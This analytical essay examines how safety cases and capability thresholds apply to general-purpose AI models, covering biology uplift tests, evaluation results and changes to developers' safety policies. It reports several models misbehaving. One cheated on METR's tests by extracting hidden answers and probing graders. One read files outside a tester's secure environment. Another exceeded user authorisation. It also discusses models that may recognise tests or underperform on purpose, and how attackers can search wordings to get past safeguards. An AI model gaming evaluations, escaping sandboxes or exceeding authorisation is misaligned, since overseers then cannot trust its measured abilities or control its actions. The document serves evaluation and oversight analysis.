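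Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and simpler, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Prescriptive rules might not have prevented the failure either, since people can fill in a checklist as carelessly as they can write an argument.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a study for NASA. They collected evidence for and against the claimed benefits of such cases but did not compare accident rates with and without them. A fair comparison would be difficult. British offshore oil platforms, for instance, have needed safety cases since the 1990s, but a new regulator took over at about the same time, after the Piper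 Alpha disaster. Confidence in safety cases therefore rests mainly on professional judgement, as does confidence in IEC 61508's software techniques.

### When repeated cases can become a rule

ONR expects that some new approaches may in time become recognised good practice for reducing risks as far as reasonably practicable. The pilot's participants suggested that guidance should begin as principles and case studies. After enough weld inspection cases, a regulator might be able to replace part of the argument with a rule such as this one:

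> A frozen model may do the first reading of X-ray films of steel pipe welds if it misses no more than one of 46 new examples of each type of actionable defect. This applies to welds of a stated thickness and films taken with stated equipment.

Before a draft rule is adopted, several developers using different models and separate assessors should have reached much the same requirement. If they all copied the first successful case, their agreement would add almost no evidence. Assessors who apply the draft rule to the same results should also reach the same verdict.

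The most important condition is that passing the test predicts good performance in the plant. Checking this means rereading films the models have cleared, since nobody would otherwise know which defects the models missed. If one weld in 100 has an actionable defect, an operator would have to reread about 2,900 films to find 29 defects. The models must have caught all 29 to confirm a detection rate of 90 per cent. Even success at ten plants would leave some doubt about whether the test predicts performance at another.

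A regulator could fix some parts of the method before it fixes the pass mark. It could already require separate results for each type of defect, a record of every test run and a new assessment whenever a model moves to a new use. These rules would make safety cases easier to compare, and a regulator could set them without knowing which detection rate is right.

The rule should also state where it stops applying. A model that passed on one kind of metal weld might fail on another, so the second would need its own safety case until there was enough experience to extend the rule to it. If an audit found a plant where an approved model detected far fewer than 90 per cent of defects, the regulator should suspend the rule for similar plants until someone could explain the difference.

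The nuclear industry does not yet have this kind of record. Adelard divides the necessary research into three overlapping phases and judges that the industry is still early in the first, which Adelard expects to take one or two years. The first AI systems for low-integrity uses would be accepted in the second phase, which could last up to five years. Adelard warns that the pace will depend on how much the industry wants to use AI and how quickly the research progresses.

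## Setting requirements for general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can put to many uses its developer did not specify, unlike the nuclear industry's weld models, which interpret one kind of picture for one purpose. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. Anthropic, an American AI company, released one called Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) lists software audits, financial analysis and data collection among the model's intended uses, and quotes a customer who left it working alone on a programming task for over 18 hours. People can also ask it about viruses, for reasons that range from studying medicine to trying to start an epidemic.

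### Where the earlier steps break down

The office robot's developers could start by describing where the robot would work and what it would do there. Anthropic can't write such a description for Opus 5.5, because customers decide how to use the model and keep finding new uses. The company's usage policy forbids some uses, but people can break the policy more easily than the robot could get past a physical barrier such as a staircase.

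Analysts use HAZOP, STPA and FRAM mainly to find accidents, but some users deliberately look for a model's failures so they can cause harm. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

An average failure rate is little comfort against such people. If one wording in 10,000 gets a forbidden answer out of a model, an ordinary user will almost never come across it. An attacker who tries 30,000 wordings has a chance of

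1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

of finding at least one, assuming the attempts are independent, and can then share it with others.

The order of work also changes. The stop-sign team set its 95 per cent requirement before anyone trained a detector, but the developer of a language model trains it first and finds out much of what it can do afterwards. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, then makes its final judgement on the version meant for release, according to its *System Card* (2026) for two related models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model.

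### Capability thresholds

Developers have mostly based requirements on what a model can do instead of how people will use it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards or restrictions. To set one, the developer chooses a harm, defines the ability that would let somebody cause it, picks tests to serve as proxies for that ability, and ties safeguards to the results.

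The larger companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI treats all three models in that family as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement.

Thresholds and IEC's integrity levels both demand more care as the danger grows, but only the integrity levels start from a tolerable frequency of harm. To set a threshold for biological weapons that way, an analyst would need to know how many groups try to make them each year, how likely each is to succeed unaided, and how much a model multiplies that likelihood. With ten groups a year and a one in 10,000 chance for each (both figures are invented), a group would succeed about once in 1,000 years. A model that multiplied each group's chance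 by 2.6 would make that about once in 385 years. Nobody can measure the number of groups or their unaided chance of success with any confidence, and a capable model might also tempt more groups to try. Developers therefore describe the dangerous ability in words and leave out the probability.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 applies two thresholds in this field, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. The card for Mythos 5.1 gives the full definitions. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats Opus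 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Much of the evidence comes from Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, because Opus 5.5 differed from it only modestly in the tests. These are some of the Mythos results, with the benchmark that Anthropic uses for each:

| Test | Benchmark | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | A score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions that include images | The experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
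| Designing DNA fragments that pass suppliers' screening | Five criteria met for all ten pathogens, by at least one method | Five criteria met for one pathogen |
| Biology experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | 4, the level of a world-leading expert | Median of 2 |

The first three tests concern CB-1. The model passed two of the benchmarks. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached the threshold, so it assumes that this one has. This assumption is cautious, but the benchmarks are weak. No argument connects a score of 0.80 with a dangerous amount of help, and a model that scored 0.79 would be about as dangerous. On the image questions, recent Claude models score between 0.55 and 0.59, more than twice the experts' average, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic intends to drop the DNA test because it increasingly doubts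 that good scores mean the designs would work in a living cell.

The CB-2 decision depends more on judgement. Specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through weapon scenarios with the model and rated its help. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a third scored it 0, and nobody scored it 4. Reviewers reported that it rarely produced new ideas, that its plans were optimistic, and that it presented guesses as firm figures. They also found errors that only an expert user was likely to catch. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses would prevent the model from replacing a rare specialist.

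One exercise is a reason for less confidence in a verdict based on what the model gets wrong. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that in this scenario the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The result doesn't show that the model has reached CB-2, since the specialists were not described as world leaders and planning a defence is a different task from making a weapon. All five teams also used the model, so nobody knows how they would have done without it.

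Anthropic argues that CB-2 can be ruled out for Opus 5.5 because the model did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had ruled it out for Mythos 5.1. This argument is reasonable once, but if a developer repeats it with every release, five modest improvements could add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals. A reviewer should ask for a comparison with a fixed reference, such as the specialists named in the definition, as well as with the previous model.

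### From the threshold to the safeguards

Anthropic protects models that it treats as CB-1 with classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report ways to bypass them, and security against theft of the model. Opus 5.5 also has the expanded safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5, which restrict legitimate biological research that could be turned to harm. Adding these safeguards before the model reaches CB-2 allows for error in the tests.

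But the threshold alone does not determine the safeguards. Anthropic also treats a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as CB-1, but released it with the protections used for Claude Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi asked why Fable 5 needed stricter biology classifiers if Opus 5 could do without them. He reports that Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 had limitations, such as misjudging the scope of a task. So after applying the threshold, Anthropic makes a second judgement about which safeguards to use, and this judgement has no published cut-off comparable to the 0.80 on the virology tasks.

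Strict safeguards also block harmless users. For example, if one biology conversation in 100,000 came from somebody dangerous, a classifier that caught 99 per cent of dangerous conversations but wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the others would block about 1,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. In August 2026 Anthropic cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85 per cent to reduce such false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Researchers who are still blocked can apply for verified access. A reviewer would want to know how many dangerous conversations the classifier let through before and after the change.

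### A laboratory trial with novices

A virology score is useful for CB-1 only if a model that answers questions well also helps an inexperienced person with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, of a type used to carry genes into cells, from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet without language models or the internet plus the latest models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers.

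The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The models may still have helped. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from a 76 per cent reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent,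 according to a standard formula.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, the team combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

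The trial is most useful as a check on the written tests. The team chose models that scored well on biology benchmarks, but they often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A high virology score is therefore weak evidence that a model can make a novice competent in the laboratory. The participants match the CB-1 definition fairly well, since most were undergraduates and about four in five studied science or a related subject.

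The trial can't establish that Opus 5.5 is below CB-1. It used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and nobody tested the use of a weapon. The trial also has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams rather than novices.

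Repeating the trial for each new model would be slow. The work ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. A developer could instead repeat the trial once a year and use the results to recalibrate the quicker tests, as long as it treats models released in between with caution.

### When the test subject cheats

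Some tests fail before the question of what they predict even arises. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. This measure matters for thresholds on AI research because a model that can work alone on projects lasting weeks might speed up the development of its successors.

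In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. In others it hid programs in its intermediate answers to reveal the tests METR would use to mark them. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

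| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The way cheating is scored can change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of the same length, solving six honestly, cheating on eight and failing six. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success and 50 per cent if the cheating attempts are left out. The same attempts therefore give a time horizon shorter than, longer than or equal to the length of these tasks, respectively.

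No single way of counting attempts in which the model cheated is right for every purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest research should not count stolen answers as successes. But the model might have solved the task honestly if METR had closed the loophole, so counting every such attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. Finding a way into a hidden test is also an ability that matters for cybersecurity. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the three results to a scale whose reading jumps by thousands of pounds when somebody puts on boots.

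METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That judgment may well be correct, but OpenAI, the company under assessment, supplied the scores, and a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it.

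METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says it did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 under similar limits. It had access for ten working days, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR did not set out to check whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

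thezvi complains that models now get the highest possible scores on Anthropic's own tests of AI research ability, and that the company bases its verdicts on impressions. Anthropic also uses other evidence, including whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research, but that measure can show the acceleration only after it has begun.

### Requirements that their author can change

A British nuclear operator cannot relax the tolerability limits that regulators set, but an AI developer that writes its own framework can relax its own requirements. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, which it describes as a voluntary framework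 (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped the commitment and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the public faces the same danger from the rivals' models, and the careful company loses influence over how the technology develops. But the new rule makes a company's restraint depend on its competitors' progress, which has nothing to do with how dangerous its own model is. The slicer's maker could not defend a weaker guard by pointing out that a competitor had started selling slicers without guards.

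Some parts of Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) make the company easier to check. The policy has sections on regular risk reports and external review, and it separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July, according to the change record in version 3.4 (2026).

One revision changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording covered help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the work. The revised policy took effect on 26 May. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but judged that it had not reached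 CB-2. Under the earlier wording, the same acknowledgement might have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had reached CB-2.

Anthropic calls the revision a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among its policy changes. The new definition is more precise, and Anthropic applied expanded safeguards to Mythos 5 anyway, so the practical effect may have been small. The timing is still a problem, because if a team rewrote a requirement two weeks before reporting that its product met it, a reviewer would ask for the product to be judged against both versions.

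Developers can also enforce their own requirements, even when doing so disrupts their release plans. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised. A requirement to stay within those limits concerns a model's behaviour rather than its ability, so it is closer to the requirements on the slicer or the robot. It could set a maximum failure rate, such as one unauthorised action in 100,000 tasks. Unless OpenAI publishes such a figure, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or what would justify releasing it later.

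### Rules from outside the company

The most detailed outside requirements are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

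For each of these, the signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, apply a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. CB-1 and CB-2 fit this form, and CB-2 is the tier not yet reached. Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework for the code and for California's frontier AI law.

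The safety margin is the code's most useful addition. If repeated runs of a virology task give scores that vary by 0.05, a developer with a cut-off of 0.80 could treat any score above 0.75 as having crossed it. But the code does not specify the cut-off, the size of the margin or a tolerable probability of an attack. It lists what developers must decide and leaves most of the decisions to them, much as ISO/PAS 8800 does for cars. This is partly because the rules grew out of company practice. GovAI reports that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

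Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits. An auditor could examine the records behind a system card and confirm that the developer ran the stated tests, fixed its cut-offs beforehand, tested the version it released and switched on the promised safeguards. Such an audit would improve on METR's position, provided that the developer could not edit the findings. It would help less in deciding whether the threshold is right. For example, an auditor who checked Anthropic only against its current policy would accept the new CB-2 wording without asking about the old one.

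In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should produce a safety case before they begin frontier training, which means training models at or beyond the limits of current ability. This addresses a weakness of thresholds, under which a developer discovers a dangerous ability only after creating it. The model may already be a hazard during testing. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside tester's secure environment and read files beyond it, an incident the company rates as low in severity.

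Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the safety case has to combine a forecast with a plan for what to do if the forecast is wrong. In an invented example, three earlier models, each trained with ten times the computing power of the one before, scored 0.30, 0.42 and 0.54 on a test of dangerous ability, where the threshold is 0.80.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The next model, with ten times more computing power, will stay below the threshold throughout training |
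| Argument | Each tenfold increase has added 0.12, so the next model should score about 0.66 |
| Assumption | The trend continues, and the model does not do worse on purpose |
| Defeater | Ability may rise suddenly, or the test may miss it |
| Answer | Test at fixed intervals, stop if the score passes 0.70, and secure the computers as if the model had already reached 0.80 |

Most of the protection comes from the last row, because a forecast from only three points is unreliable. Someone other than the project's manager should have the power to stop training.

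Developers already write parts of such arguments. Anthropic's risk report makes eight main claims in its reasoning about misaligned models, which are models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. One claim is that models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and another is that the company has considered the right threats. The report also lists reasons for doubt, which are defeaters although it does not use that term. These include that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The second reason is especially hard to answer, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also pass any further tests that it recognises.

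For weapons, the argument changes once a model crosses a threshold. On CB-2, Anthropic argues that the model lacks the ability, and the evidence comes from testing it with its safeguards removed. On CB-1, Anthropic argues that safeguards prevent people from using an ability the model may have, and the evidence comes from people trying to defeat those safeguards. An outside regulator would need to examine both arguments, since a developer can go from relying on a model's lack of ability to relying on safeguards in a single release.

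### Common thresholds or one for each developer

One argument for setting the same thresholds for every developer is that attackers can choose which model to use. If four companies restrict help with weapons and a fifth doesn't, an attacker will use the fifth company's model. Strict thresholds at the other four then reduce the danger much less than readers of their safety reports would expect. A common rule would also remove the problem that led Anthropic to tie its pause to its competitors' progress, because a company that stopped would know that its rivals had to stop at the same point.

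Common thresholds would also be easier for the public to follow. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people with basic technical training. But OpenAI's framework compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Hong and colleagues compared it with the internet of 2025. The same model could therefore look more dangerous against the 2021 baseline.

The case for letting developers set their own thresholds is strongest where the science is unsettled. A law passed a few years ago might have made the experts' average score on the virology questions a limit for all developers. The laboratory trial suggests that this score would have been a poor measure of how much a model helps a novice. Anthropic can drop its DNA test when it loses confidence in it, whereas a legislature might take years to do so. Developers would also be tempted to train their models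 for a single public test with large commercial consequences.

Developers also differ in how much control they keep over their models. A company that runs its model on its own computers can screen conversations, verify biologists' credentials and withdraw access. A company that lets anybody download its model gives up most of those protections, because users can remove safeguards and the company can't recall the copies. The same ability may therefore justify different decisions. This is a reason to vary the safeguards, but not the definition of the dangerous ability.

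The most practical approach is to set the same harm, ability and comparison group for every developer, and let developers propose tests and safeguards that a regulator can reject. Common reporting rules could come sooner, since they don't require agreement on how much help from a model is too much. They could require every developer to test a version of its model without safeguards, publish results under each way of scoring cheating, and apply both the old and new wording for a year after changing a threshold. Under such rules, OpenAI would have had to report all three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic to publish a second CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5.
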